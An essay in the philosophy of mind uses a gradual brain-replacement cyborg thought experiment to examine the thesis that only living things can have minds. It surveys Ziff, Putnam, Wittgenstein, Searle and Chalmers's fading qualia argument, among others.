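# Cyborgs and the claim that only living organisms have minds

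## The case of a living body with an electronic control centre

The living cyborg is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Surgeons gradually replace a woman's brain and spinal cord with electronic parts until no living cell remains in them. The electronics now regulate her breathing and blood pressure and move her arms. Her heart, lungs, muscles and skin are still living tissue. She behaves and talks as she did before, and if friends ask, she says she feels no different. Douglas Long described such a patient in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), adapting an example by another philosopher, William Lycan.

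Some philosophers hold the life-is-necessary thesis, which says that only living things can literally have sensations, beliefs and desires. The woman is a better test of this thesis than the robots that most of the argument has been about, because a robot differs from a human being in too many ways at once. It has no cells or nervous system, it was never a child, and an engineer chose how it would behave. Someone who denies that the robot feels pain can cite any or all of these differences without saying which one matters. The woman has a human body and a human past, but she lacks living tissue in her brain and spinal cord. Anyone who denies that she feels pain has to explain why that tissue matters so much, while those who accept that she does have to say what, if anything, the rest of her flesh contributes.

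In the story, each electronic part must receive the same signals as the nerve cell it replaces and send the signals that cell would have sent, so that the signals inside her nervous system stay the same, along with what she says and does. Long notes that sensation and emotion seem to depend partly on chemicals that bind to receptors on living cells, so a device that copied only the electrical signals would not be enough. No surgeon can do anything close to this, but the thought experiment assumes that the engineering succeeds and leaves open whether she still feels anything.

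### Five stages and two comparison cases

The surgeons could stop at any point, or continue past the nervous system into the rest of the body. Five points in this process recur in the arguments and are numbered here for reference.

- Stage 1: electronic parts have taken the place of a few neurons (nerve cells). The rest of the brain is intact and works with them.
- Stage 2: electronics have replaced most of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, on which perception, speech and planning depend. Losing this much tissue would ordinarily leave a patient with little or no conscious life, and yet she goes on talking.
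- Stage 3: the whole central nervous system is electronic and the body is organic. The device that does its work is the electronic control centre. It has to manage breathing and body temperature as well as conversation.
- Stage 4: most of the organs and limbs are artificial too. Perhaps the skin, the liver and some muscle are left.
- Stage 5: nothing living remains. The result is an android, a humanlike machine with no living parts, though one with an unusual history.

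The electronics can stay the same from stage 3 to stage 5. Someone who thinks the woman at stage 3 has a mind but the android at stage 5 does not must therefore think that the heart, gut and skin make the difference. Someone who thinks her mind was already gone by stage 3 must hold that a living body cannot make up for the lost neurons.

The surgeons could instead have kept the brain and replaced everything else. The first comparison case is therefore a living brain in an artificial body. In C. L. Moore's 1944 story "No Woman Born", a dancer loses her whole body in a fire and her brain goes into a supple mechanical one. A reader is unlikely to doubt that the dancer can think, although almost everything that made her an animal has gone.

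The other comparison case is an organic body that its makers built with an electronic controller and that never had a brain. It could match the woman at stage 3 cell for cell and circuit for circuit. They would differ only in their pasts, because she has needs and attachments that began while she was fully biological and this body does not. Part of this idea is already under discussion in medicine. *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) considers using stem cells to grow "bodyoids", bodies that could not be conscious or perceive anything, as a source of organs for transplant. A human bodyoid would be roughly the body in this comparison without its controller.

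### Pacemakers and replaced brains

The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", comes from a plan for space travel. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, argued that it would make more sense to adapt the astronaut's body to space than to carry an earthly environment along. One component was a small implanted pump capsule, already tried in rats and rabbits, that releases a drug slowly for months. Joined to a sensor, it forms a control loop in which the sensor reads the blood pressure, the device compares the reading with a target, and the difference sets the dose. They even proposed a fuel cell that would take over from the lungs. All of this would run without the astronaut's attention, as the body's own regulation does, "leaving man free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

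In Clynes and Kline's plan, machinery regulates the body and the living brain does the thinking. A pacemaker fits this plan well. It helps regulate the heart, and since hardly anyone supposes that people think with their heart muscle, the implant raises no doubt about whether the patient still has a mind. An electronic control centre takes over the thinking, which Clynes and Kline wanted to leave to the astronaut. They come closest to this idea when they discuss psychosis, where they admit that nobody could yet design a complete servomechanism (a self-correcting control device) for the condition.

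How much machinery makes someone a cyborg is a matter of taste. Kelly (2017), in *Are you a Cyborg?*, suspects that most people would not apply the word to someone with a pacemaker. He considers either counting the artificial parts and placing people along a continuum, or asking which part is artificial, such as an arm, a heart or a brain of silicon chips. The count is nearly useless for a question about minds, because a woman with two mechanical arms and a mechanical heart may well have more machinery than the patient at stage 2, yet nobody wonders whether she can still feel pain.

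From here on, "cyborg" means an organism in which artificial parts work together with living ones. This includes people with pacemakers, though the argument doesn't depend on including them. Since a cyborg must be an organism by this definition, calling the woman at stage 3 a cyborg assumes that she is an organism. The label is therefore provisional at stage 3, and even more so at stage 4.

### Signs of life, and functionalism

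Biologists usually characterise life by a list of properties. The University of Minnesota's *Definition of Life*, a textbook chapter, lists eight: order (which includes having cells), response to stimuli, reproduction, growth and development, homeostasis, energy processing, adaptation, and evolution. Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions within a narrow range. Energy processing, or metabolism, is the chemical activity by which a living thing takes in energy and maintains and rebuilds itself. The woman at stage 3 does well on this list. Her gut breaks down food, her cells divide, and a cut on her hand heals. Homeostasis is a mixed case, because her sweat glands still cool her but the signal to start now comes from a circuit.

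The list fails as a strict test. Mules cannot reproduce but are plainly alive, while viruses evolve but have no metabolism of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* reviews the rival definitions and expects no consensus. NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", might include viruses and exclude mules. Long settles for a looser standard that counts anything with enough of the usual features as alive. *Life* also records a disagreement that bears directly on the later stages. Some definitions tie life to a material, perhaps the biochemistry of life on Earth, and others tie it to a kind of organisation. If organisation is what counts, a machine could in principle be alive, and the absence of flesh at stage 5 would not by itself prove that the machine is not alive.

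Something can also be alive without being an organism, such as a donated liver that surgeons keep alive outside the body for a while. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes an organism in the everyday sense as something that keeps itself alive and makes more things of the same kind, though plants strain this idea because a small piece of one can often regrow the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* adds boundaries and integration, describing alligators, mushrooms and whales as physically bounded, fairly well integrated and autonomous. Here, an organism means an individual living thing, a bounded whole whose parts work together to keep it alive. This definition leaves out reproduction because mules are organisms but are usually sterile. At stage 3 the woman's parts work together to keep her alive, but the part that does much of the coordinating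 is not itself alive, and none of these definitions settles whether that matters.

A functionalist will ask why any of this should bear on the cyborg's mind. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, so it can occur in any material that does the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a simplified account of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to make the sufferer anxious, believe that her body has been harmed and want the pain to stop, and she winces or moans unless a stronger desire prevents it. In human beings, some kind of nerve cell activity presumably fills this role. If an inorganic state fills it in an android, the android is in pain too.

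According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), functionalists hold that having a certain function is all there is to being a mental state of a certain sort. This is a much stronger claim than that pain has a use, which hardly anyone denies. The philosopher Ned Block, quoted by Closer to Truth, compares mental states with kidneys. The scientific concept of a kidney is of something that filters the blood and keeps certain chemicals in balance, so a machine that did both jobs in a body would count as a kidney. By stipulation, something still fills every role in the woman's nervous system after her operations, so functionalism implies that she still has mental states. Philosophers who resist this conclusion deny that filling the roles is enough, and they disagree about what else she would need.

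### Three questions, and three places for the biological requirement

The case raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether she is an organism, whether she has mental states, and whether she is the same individual as the woman who first went into the operating theatre.

An oak is an organism, but we need not think it has beliefs. According to Long, Descartes thought that the mind is conscious without being alive, which would allow for mental states without an organism. A man in an irreversible coma may have no mental states left and still be the person his family visits. And the patient at stage 3 could turn out to have a full mental life but to have come into existence during the surgery, with another woman's memories.

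Kelly distinguishes person from personality, which helps with the question about sameness. A calm man may become short-tempered after a head injury without becoming someone else. In the woman's case, by contrast, the personality is stipulated to stay the same, and the doubt is about who has it. Long calls the android at the end of the process a "functional replica" of the patient, which suggests that it is not the patient, since a replica is distinct from the thing it copies.

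If the life-is-necessary thesis is true and the cyborg is not a living thing, she has no sensations or beliefs. If she is a living thing, she may have them, but the thesis does not imply that she does, just as it does not imply that an oak has a mind.

Philosophers who think that minds need biology disagree about what has to be biological. Long applies the requirement to the subject as a whole, the one who has the pain or wants the drink. The woman at stage 3 could meet it without any living neurons in her skull, provided that she still counts as an organism.

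The requirement could instead lie in the nervous tissue. The plainest example is the identity thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with functionalism and on which each type of mental state is identical with a particular type of neural state. If pain is a state of living neurons in the brain, she cannot be in pain at stage 3, however healthy her heart and lungs. (Some philosophers think the identity thesis more accommodating than this.)

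The requirement could instead be metabolism. At stage 3 her body metabolises but her control centre does not, so whether she meets the requirement depends on whether the control centre itself must metabolise. With a living brain in an artificial body, all the nervous tissue is present and metabolising, but it is unclear whether the subject as a whole is still a living thing.

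## The claim that only living things can feel, 1953 to 1977

The American philosopher Paul Ziff stated the life-is-necessary thesis most bluntly in "The Feelings of Robots", a five-page paper published in *Analysis* in January 1959. He did not consider a patient with a living body and an electronic brain, but later writers adopted his contrast between robots and organisms. Much of the difficulty in classifying the woman at stage 3 comes from trying to fit her into that contrast.

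### Ziff's argument

Ziff uses "robot" to mean an artefact assembled from manufactured parts. A robot in this sense is a mechanism, not an organism, and it can break down but cannot die. According to *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Ziff thinks that when we speak literally, only an expression that refers to a living creature can be the subject of "feels tired". "The robot" refers to something that is not alive, so "The robot feels tired" is a contradiction. The sentence may still work as a figure of speech, as when a driver calls an old car tired.

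Ziff treats consciousness, reasoning and intention in the same way. In his view, a robot may calculate, but it does not literally reason. It may take a book without borrowing it, or say the words of an apology without apologizing. A robot taking a book might look the same to an onlooker as a person borrowing one, but Ziff holds that the robot has no intention behind the movement.

Ziff also argues, without relying on grammar, that what a robot does depends on "the whim of the man who makes it". An engineer could build one that acts exhausted after lifting a feather, or cries out when someone strokes it gently, and nobody would conclude that lifting the feather had tired it. If the engineer instead makes it cry out when burned, the behaviour looks more sensible, but the robot still cries out because the engineer wanted it to. He concludes that there are no psychological truths about robots,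 only about the people who make them.

Someone who accepted the argument about whims but rejected the one about language would say that "The robot feels tired" makes sense but is false.

Ziff's argument is about language, so he could grant engineers a robot as lifelike as they please and still say that it feels nothing. The meanings of the words would settle the matter, just as the meaning of "bachelor" settles whether any bachelors are married. Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a similar point in his *Blue Book*. He says that a century earlier someone might have asked whether a machine could liquefy a gas, which was a question for engineers. But "A machine thinks" seemed to him somehow nonsensical, as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, therefore denies that Ziff's argument depends on a particular state of technology. But if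 the argument rests on a rule about English words, an opponent can ask whether English has such a rule.

### Scriven's change of mind, and Smart

Michael Scriven defended a view like Ziff's in 1953 but had withdrawn it by 1963. A test he proposed in 1960 partly explains the change. In this test, engineers build a robot that cannot lie and teach it English, including the words for feelings. They then ask it whether it has feelings or only behaves as if it did. Scriven thought that if the robot understood the question, we should take its answer seriously, because it could not lie.

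Ziff would reply that a robot can say the words of a report without reporting anything. It may have learned to produce the word "pain" on the right occasions without the word meaning anything to it. But children also learn the word from other people, who correct them. Ziff needs to explain why this teaching gives the word meaning for the child but not for the robot, and "because the child is alive" only repeats the claim in dispute. The woman at stage 3 learned the word as a child, from scraped knees and toothache. She knew what it meant before the surgery, so the doubt in her case is whether she still has any pain to report.

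J. J. C. Smart answered Ziff in "Professor Ziff on Robots", a two-page paper in the April 1959 issue of *Analysis*. Smart was a materialist who argued in "Sensations and Brain Processes", from the same year, that sensations are brain processes and that science increasingly allows us to see organisms as physico-chemical mechanisms. If organisms are mechanisms, calling robots mechanisms does not show that they are not alive.

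Ziff's answer is to use "mechanism" more narrowly, for things that people put together from manufactured parts, which excludes frogs. This preserves the contrast between the frog and the robot, but they now differ in where they came from and what their parts are like. It is not obvious why either difference should settle whether something can be tired.

### Putnam's Oscar

Putnam (1964) gave the fullest reply of the period in *Robots*. He imagines a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, which means that the same psychological theory, with the same states and the same laws connecting them, is the best account of both, whatever they are made of. Psychological isomorphism neither requires similar behaviour nor follows from it, since two people can obey the same psychological laws and act quite differently, and a robot could reproduce one man's behaviour by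 rote. If the human brain is a neural net with a certain program, a robot with the same net built from electronic switches would qualify. The woman at stage 3 also qualifies, by stipulation.

Putnam considers two arguments similar to the one about whims. According to the first, a robot plays back its behaviour as a phonograph record plays music, so when we laugh at its joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam answers that a robot with only a library of prepared routines could never learn anything its programmer did not know, and so would not be isomorphic to a human being. He imagines instead a robot that is as helpless at "birth" as a baby and grows up among people. If it one day invents a joke, the programmer invented only a system that could produce jokes, not the joke itself. According to the second argument, a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram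 it to do the reverse of what it did before. Putnam replies that nobody could reprogram Oscar any further than a surgeon might reprogram a criminal by operating on his brain, and that if the man could still learn and change afterwards, the surgeon would not have made a monster of him.

These arguments also prove too much. They rely on the robot being an artefact whose designer settled its behaviour in advance. As far as we know, we are not like that, but we could be wrong about our history. If we learned that superior beings had built us and foreseen every remark we make, we would not conclude that we had never been in pain.

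I do not think Ziff can rescue the argument about whims as it stands. He could say that Oscar's wants still come from someone else's, because an engineer chose how Oscar learns. But then he needs to explain why the origin of a want makes it less the robot's own. Long later tried to explain this by appealing to the needs of living things. The argument has hardly any force against the woman, because no engineer decided what should tire her. The surgeons made each part to match an existing cell, so if she groans after carrying coal upstairs and not after lifting a feather, that is because she was like that before the surgery. They could have rigged the electronics so that a feather exhausted her, but they might have done much the same to her living brain.

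Putnam reports another argument that Ziff gave him in conversation, but warns that Ziff might not endorse it in this form. Its premises are that only living things can be conscious and that no mechanism is alive. To support the second premise, Ziff describes something in a garden that looks and grows like a flower. If its owner took it apart and found gears, vacuum tubes and miniature furnaces, he would say "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". Ziff infers that structure, not behaviour, determines whether a thing is alive.

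Putnam accepts that only living things can be conscious and attacks the premise about mechanisms. He imagines a designer who makes two artificial people, one from soft stuff like protoplasm and the other from hardware. Both fit the same psychological theory and are programmed to the same extent. On Ziff's account, we may have to call the soft one alive and conscious and the hard one an unconscious machine. Putnam, speaking only for his own use of English, does not think the word "alive" commits him to this. He suspects that the flower is a misleading example, because plants show little behaviour and so we judge them by structure. If something looks and acts like an animal, the organisation of its behaviour should count for much more. Oscar is built like a machine but behaves like a living thing, which would explain why some people find it obvious that he is a machine and others that he is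 alive.

Putnam also rejects the charge that "Oscar is alive" is a contradiction, though he allows that it may be false. Nobody can imagine a married bachelor, but readers of science fiction can easily imagine a robot that is in love or mad with power.

This last objection seems to me weaker than the one about soft and hard bodies. Readers can also imagine a vain mirror or a teapot with opinions, but few would conclude that a mirror could literally be vain, and Ziff was careful to say "literally". The soft android is harder for him to answer. He can accept that it is alive and might have feelings, since his thesis allows for artificial life. But he then has to explain why soft parts should matter so much when everything else is the same, and a rule of English cannot explain that.

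Putnam thinks the arguments for Oscar's consciousness are just as bad as those against it, and he does not claim that Oscar is conscious. He also denies that the place of a word like "anger" in a psychological theory fixes its whole meaning, although he became one of the founders of functionalism a few years later. In his view, the question of whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", because "robots are conscious" has no truth value until we decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community.

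Putnam imagines that the robots build their own machines, which he calls ROBOTS and the robots regard as mere machines. A robot philosopher who knows everything about how a ROBOT works, physically and psychologically, may still wonder whether it is conscious. Putnam says that we can see from outside that the philosopher has nothing further to find out, and that we are in the same position towards robots. If we have to decide whether robots are conscious, Putnam would decide that they are, because discriminating by the hardness of someone's body parts seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the same meeting, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote".

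The woman does not need to be voted into the linguistic community, because she has belonged to it since she learned to talk. She would stop being a member only if the community decided to exclude her. On Putnam's view, she is conscious at stage 3 as long as her neighbours keep treating her as they always have, and probably at stage 5 as well. Anyone who thinks that all her neighbours could be wrong about whether she is in pain will find this hard to accept.

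### What behaves like a living human being

Ziff's appeal to rules of language and Putnam's appeal to a linguistic community have something in common with Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. Around sections 281 to 284, Wittgenstein asks how we get the idea that things can feel. He tells the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and says one might as well ascribe a sensation to a number. Then he tells the reader to look at a wriggling fly, where pain seems able to get "a foothold". He means that we can make sense of the idea of pain in the fly's case but not in the stone's, without claiming that the fly is in pain. He adds that a corpse also seems beyond the reach of pain, and that all our reactions to the living differ from our reactions to the dead.

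In section 281, Wittgenstein writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one, that it has sensations, that it sees or is blind, or that it is conscious or unconscious. He answers the objection that a pot in a fairy tale can see and hear by saying that the pot can also talk. In section 360, he denies that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement. He writes that we say only of a human being, or something like one, that it thinks, and adds that we also say it of dolls and no doubt of ghosts.

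Both Ziff and Putnam could have quoted Wittgenstein in support of their views, Ziff for the words "living human being" and Putnam for "behaves like". Wittgenstein does not say whether a robot could be enough like us to count as having feelings, and his readers have disagreed about it.

John Cook, writing in 1969, argues that sensations have an essential connection to living organisms. He reads Wittgenstein as attacking a picture of sensations as objects that we observe inside ourselves and could identify without reference to a body that expresses them. If that picture were right, a stone or a cooking pot might have a pain. Cook thinks that once we give it up and treat sensations as states of living organisms, we can see how words for sensations connect with natural expressions of them, such as crying out. Long finds this reading promising, but notes that although Cook gives a reason to think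 that whatever has sensations must be able to express them, he gives no reason to think that only a living thing could do that.

Oswald Hanfling later took the opposite view. On his reading, what matters is how closely a machine's behaviour resembles ours, for example in whether it engages our sympathies. He imagines androids that join in our talk of thoughts and pains, tell lies, and express resentment when someone calls them machines. In his view, their material and origin should not stop us from treating them as people.

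Long objects that Hanfling assumes that words of resentment would express resentment. To show that movement is not enough, Long describes a toy beetle that runs on a watch battery and crawls realistically across the table. Once we know it is a toy, we cannot see its crawling as a sign of pain, although a real beetle might move in the same way. The example shows that knowing what a thing is can change how we see its movements. But Hanfling's android does much more than crawl, and a person who had lived with one for ten years might not lose all sympathy for it after learning what was in its chest.

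Cook and Hanfling disagree about the android at stage 5, but they could agree about the woman at stage 3. Her behaviour is unchanged, which is enough for Hanfling. Cook requires a living organism that expresses its sensations, and she sweats, blushes and weeps. If she is an organism, she seems to meet his condition even though she has no living neurons. If she is not, it is much less clear what he should say about her tears. Wittgenstein's examples do not help, because nobody doubts that the fly is alive and the stone is not.

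### The two metal men of Oz

Putnam had agreed with Ziff that only living things can be conscious. In *Consciousness and Life*, Matthews (1977) examined that premise using L. Frank Baum's children's books. In *Ozma of Oz*, Dorothy finds a clockwork man, Tik-Tok, who has run down. According to his label, he thinks, speaks, acts "and Does Everything but Live". When she winds him up, he does everything listed on the label. Tik-Tok insists that he is not alive, and no one in the story doubts it.

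If the story of Tik-Tok makes sense, then something can think without being alive. Even if Ziff were right that robots are mechanisms and that no mechanism is alive, it would not follow that robots have no minds. He would no doubt answer that Tik-Tok "thinks" only in the way that a pot in a fairy tale sees. But the premise that only living things can be conscious now needs an argument, and neither Ziff nor Putnam gave one.

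Matthews connects the question with Descartes, who he says tried to break the conceptual link between being conscious and being alive. Aristotle had counted perception and thought among the powers of living things, along with nutrition and growth. Descartes held that the principle by which we are nourished is wholly distinct from the one by which we think, which he called the mind. On his view a person is alive only because her body is alive, so we cannot infer that something is alive from the fact that it is conscious.

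As Long points out, Descartes separated thinking from living by assigning thinking to something immaterial, and most people who think a robot could be conscious do not believe in immaterial minds. They may agree with Descartes that thinking does not require life, but they need a different reason to believe it.

Baum's other metal man, the Tin Woodman, was once an ordinary woodcutter. A witch enchanted his axe so that it cut off his legs, then his arms, then his head, and finally split his torso, and each time a tinsmith replaced what he had lost. By the end he is at stage 5, with nothing living left. This resembles the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank, except that the Woodman's new parts are of a different material and he remembers what happened. He tells Dorothy the story as his own. Tik-Tok has no such past, because Smith and Tinker built him complete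 in their workshop.

If the Woodman and Tik-Tok had exactly the same works inside, only the Woodman's past could make him alive when Tik-Tok is not. That is hard to believe, since a corpse was once alive too. The Woodman's past is more relevant to whether he is the man who used to chop wood than to whether he is alive.

The order of the accidents also matters, because the Woodman lost his head before his trunk. For a while he had a tin head and tin limbs on a living body. Baum does not explain what controlled him, and the Woodman says his head is quite empty. Otherwise he was in much the same condition as the woman at stage 3, but with artificial limbs as well.

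Ziff's argument does not clearly apply to him at that point, or to her. Ziff called robots "mechanisms, not organisms", as if nothing could be partly both. Borderline forms of life such as viruses did not threaten his argument, because the robots he had in mind were clearly not alive, but the woman at stage 3 is not clearly lifeless. "Feels tired" may well require a living subject, yet that rule does not specify how much of the subject has to be living, or which part. The flower in the garden raises the same problem. Suppose its owner takes it apart and finds living roots, leaves and petals, and a small circuit that controls when the petals open. He would have some reason to say both "what a clever mechanism" and "what an unusual plant".

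## Replacing the brain neuron by neuron, from 1980

Baum's tinsmith replaced a man piece by piece, but Baum doesn't say what happened to the man's brain. From 1980, philosophers asked what a person would experience as electronic parts replaced her brain cells one at a time. The question grew out of a dispute about computer programs, in which John Searle claimed that brains produce minds through their particular biological powers.

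### What a replacement part would have to do

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argues that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program. He imagines himself locked in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside think his answers come from a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing he lacks.

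Searle does understand English, and he thinks the explanation is biological. He is an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, which under certain conditions can cause perception, understanding and learning. These are the brain's "causal powers". On his view, anything else with intentionality (the property of being about something, as a belief may be about hamburgers) must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle calls this a trivial consequence of his view, and it gives a surgeon replacing neurons almost no guidance. Each replacement must be able to contribute to producing a mind as the neuron did, but Searle does not say which of the neuron's features make that contribution.

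Searle is more definite that copying the brain's pattern of firing would not be enough. Some of his critics proposed a program that copies the sequence of firings at the synapses (the junctions between neurons) of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replies by imagining the computer replaced with water pipes. A man turns valves according to a rule book, each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and correct Chinese answers come out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand the answers, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's ability to produce mental states. A replacement part that only passed on the right signals at the right times might have the same defect.

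None of this requires the part to be alive. Searle allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and he treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. So he has no objection in principle to the woman at stage 3 having a mind. He would want to know whether her electronics have the relevant powers, and the right organisation alone would not convince him.

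### Pylyshyn's chips and Searle's three outcomes

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to Searle in the same issue of the journal, in *The 'causal power' of machines* (1980). He imagined chips gradually replacing a speaker's brain cells, each chip giving the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaced. The speaker would go on talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, she would eventually stop meaning anything by what she said. Her words would be noises that the circuits caused her to make, and nothing in the conversation would show when this had happened. Pylyshyn offered this as a reason to doubt Searle's view.

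Godfrey-Smith's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) suggests that this may have been the first argument of its kind, but Mandik's *Robot Pain* traces versions back at least to Gilbert Harman's work of 1973.

Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) describes the case from the patient's point of view and distinguishes three outcomes. In the best, the chips reproduce her mental life along with her behaviour, and she notices no change. Searle thought it absurd to expect this of silicon, but he regarded that as an empirical judgement that he could not prove by reasoning alone.

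In the worst outcome for the patient's mind, her conscious experience shrinks while her behaviour stays the same. When her doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees, she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, outside her control, that she sees a red object. Eventually she has no conscious experience, and her behaviour continues unchanged.

In the remaining possibility, the chips keep her mind going but fail to turn her intentions into movement, so she is paralysed, fully conscious but unable to show it. The woman at stage 3, by contrast, walks and talks as she always did. An observer could easily tell the paralysed patient from the other two, but could not tell those two from each other. Searle wanted to show that the causes of experience and the causes of behaviour could be separated, even if in a normal brain the same processes are responsible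 for both.

### The fading qualia argument

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tries to show that experience would not shrink in this way. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. He defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation consists of how many parts it has, which states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on outside inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a description of a brain at the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough.

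His argument starts from the opposite view and derives something hard to believe from it:

1. Suppose that a silicon system could have the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious human brain and yet experience nothing, because it is silicon.
2. Then a series of systems connects the two. Each has one more chip and one neuron fewer than the last, and all of them have the same organisation.
3. Experience is rich at the start of the series and absent at the end, so it either vanishes at a single step or fades over many steps.
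4. It does not vanish at a single step.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational, has nothing wrong with the way its mind functions, and is mistaken about nearly everything it experiences.
6. There are no such systems.
7. So the supposition in premise 1 is false, and the silicon system is conscious too.

In support of premise 4, Chalmers points out that if the presence of experience could depend on a single neuron, a surgeon could turn a whole field of experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. The laws of nature would then contain a jump unlike any we know of, and its position would be arbitrary, since there is no apparent reason for it to come at half the neurons rather than a quarter.

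Chalmers uses the example of a basketball game to show what is supposed to be wrong with the middle of the series. Suppose the woman is at the game. At 0 per cent replacement, the players' uniforms look bright red and yellow to her, the crowd is deafening, and she has a throbbing headache. She reports all this correctly.

At 100 per cent she is at stage 3. She complains about her head in the same words, but by supposition she feels nothing and sees no colours. This is strange, but Chalmers concedes that it may be reasonable to think a system could be so wrong about its experience in this extreme case, since in a sense there is nobody there to be wrong.

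At 50 per cent she is still conscious, but only dimly. The red has faded to a tepid pink, the roar of the crowd is a distant rumble, and her headache is the mildest twinge. Shades of red that once looked different to her now look the same. Yet she exclaims at how vivid the uniforms are. Given samples of cloth, she sorts the shades correctly and says that each looks different. She says her head is killing her and asks for an aspirin.

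The absurdity is that the woman at 50 per cent is wrong about her experience even though she is attentive and reasons as well as she ever did. She has a twinge, sincerely judges that it is a throbbing pain, and could not correct herself however carefully she attended to it. Faint experience is not absurd in itself, and neither is being wrong about one's experience when distracted or confused. People's experience fades whenever they fall asleep, but their attention and judgement fade too, and they don't insist that they are wide awake and seeing bright colours. Chalmers says that in every familiar case, a rational and attentive conscious being can form roughly accurate judgements about what it experiences.

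Searle's blind patient seems to avoid the problem because she is not mistaken. She knows that she is going blind but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the workings of her brain would correspond to this knowledge or to her horror. Her remaining neurons are doing just what they did when she believed she was enjoying the game, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips support her new beliefs. This reply seems right as long as beliefs depend on how the brain works, since a change in thought as large as that from "nice game" to "I am going blind" should show up somewhere in the processing.

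Premise 6 is weaker. People with blindness denial are blind but insist that they can see, so people can be massively wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is damaged and the woman's is not. But *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Ned Block's objection that her introspection is misfiring completely, which sounds like damage. Chalmers calls her healthy because her brain is organised like a healthy one, but the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters. The evidence for premise 6 also comes entirely from people whose brains consist of living neurons. It shows that they judge their experience fairly well when their brains function normally, but nobody has observed a brain that functions normally with half its neurons gone.

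The premise is more attractive in the case of pain, though, because it is easier to believe that someone could be wrong about the exact shade she sees than that she could be wrong in thinking she is in agony. Mandik relies on this in his version of the argument, inferring that the patient is in pain from the claim that it still seems to her that she is. An opponent will ask whether "seems" means that she judges and says she is in pain, which the surgery preserves by stipulation, or that she feels pain, which the opponent has not granted.

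Chalmers's companion argument, "dancing qualia", imagines experience changing suddenly instead of fading. Surgeons install a silicon copy of one small circuit beside the original in a patient's brain, with a switch that passes control between them. If the material made a difference to experience, an apple might look red to her, then blue, as someone flipped the switch back and forth. Yet she would notice nothing, because switching would leave her functional organisation unchanged. In 1995 Chalmers thought this the more powerful of the two arguments, but Mogensen reports that he has since changed his mind.

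Mogensen rejects the choice between vanishing and fading. Suppose admirers replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still bronze, but there is never a fainter bronze statue or a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, halfway through the surgery it may be unclear whether the woman has a brain, and so unclear whether she has her original headache. She would not have a milder one. On this view, nobody in the series is definitely both conscious and badly mistaken. The view depends on two controversial claims, that there can be borderline cases of consciousness and that experience depends on the pattern as a whole. Someone who thinks experience requires living neurons and rejects either claim still has to explain the woman's twinge.

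### Whether the part would have to be alive

All of these arguments assume that a chip can do a neuron's job. Godfrey-Smith objects that "the same job" is not as exact as the argument requires, because functional similarity comes in degrees. Timing is the simplest example. A process in the chip may take a millisecond longer, or two processes that used to coincide may now occur at slightly different times. As the surgeons replace more neurons, such differences accumulate in the brain and in the patient's behavior. Her experience may therefore change too, "First a little, then a lot."

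Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy. The same neuron in the same situation might give any output within a certain range, so a chip that stays within that range does as well as the neuron reliably could. Godfrey-Smith replies that Chalmers is considering one operation at a time. Neurons change through their own activity and do not respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way, so a duplicate that is close enough today may have diverged from the original by next year.

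The biology of neurons makes replacing them harder. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth borrows an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain, but it spreads freely through cell membranes instead of staying at the synapses, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites research suggesting that neurons fire some of their spikes (the electrical pulses they signal with) to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, when a neuron fires depends partly on what it needs to stay healthy. Seth thinks it is "hard and perhaps impossible to separate what they do from what they are" when it comes to brains.

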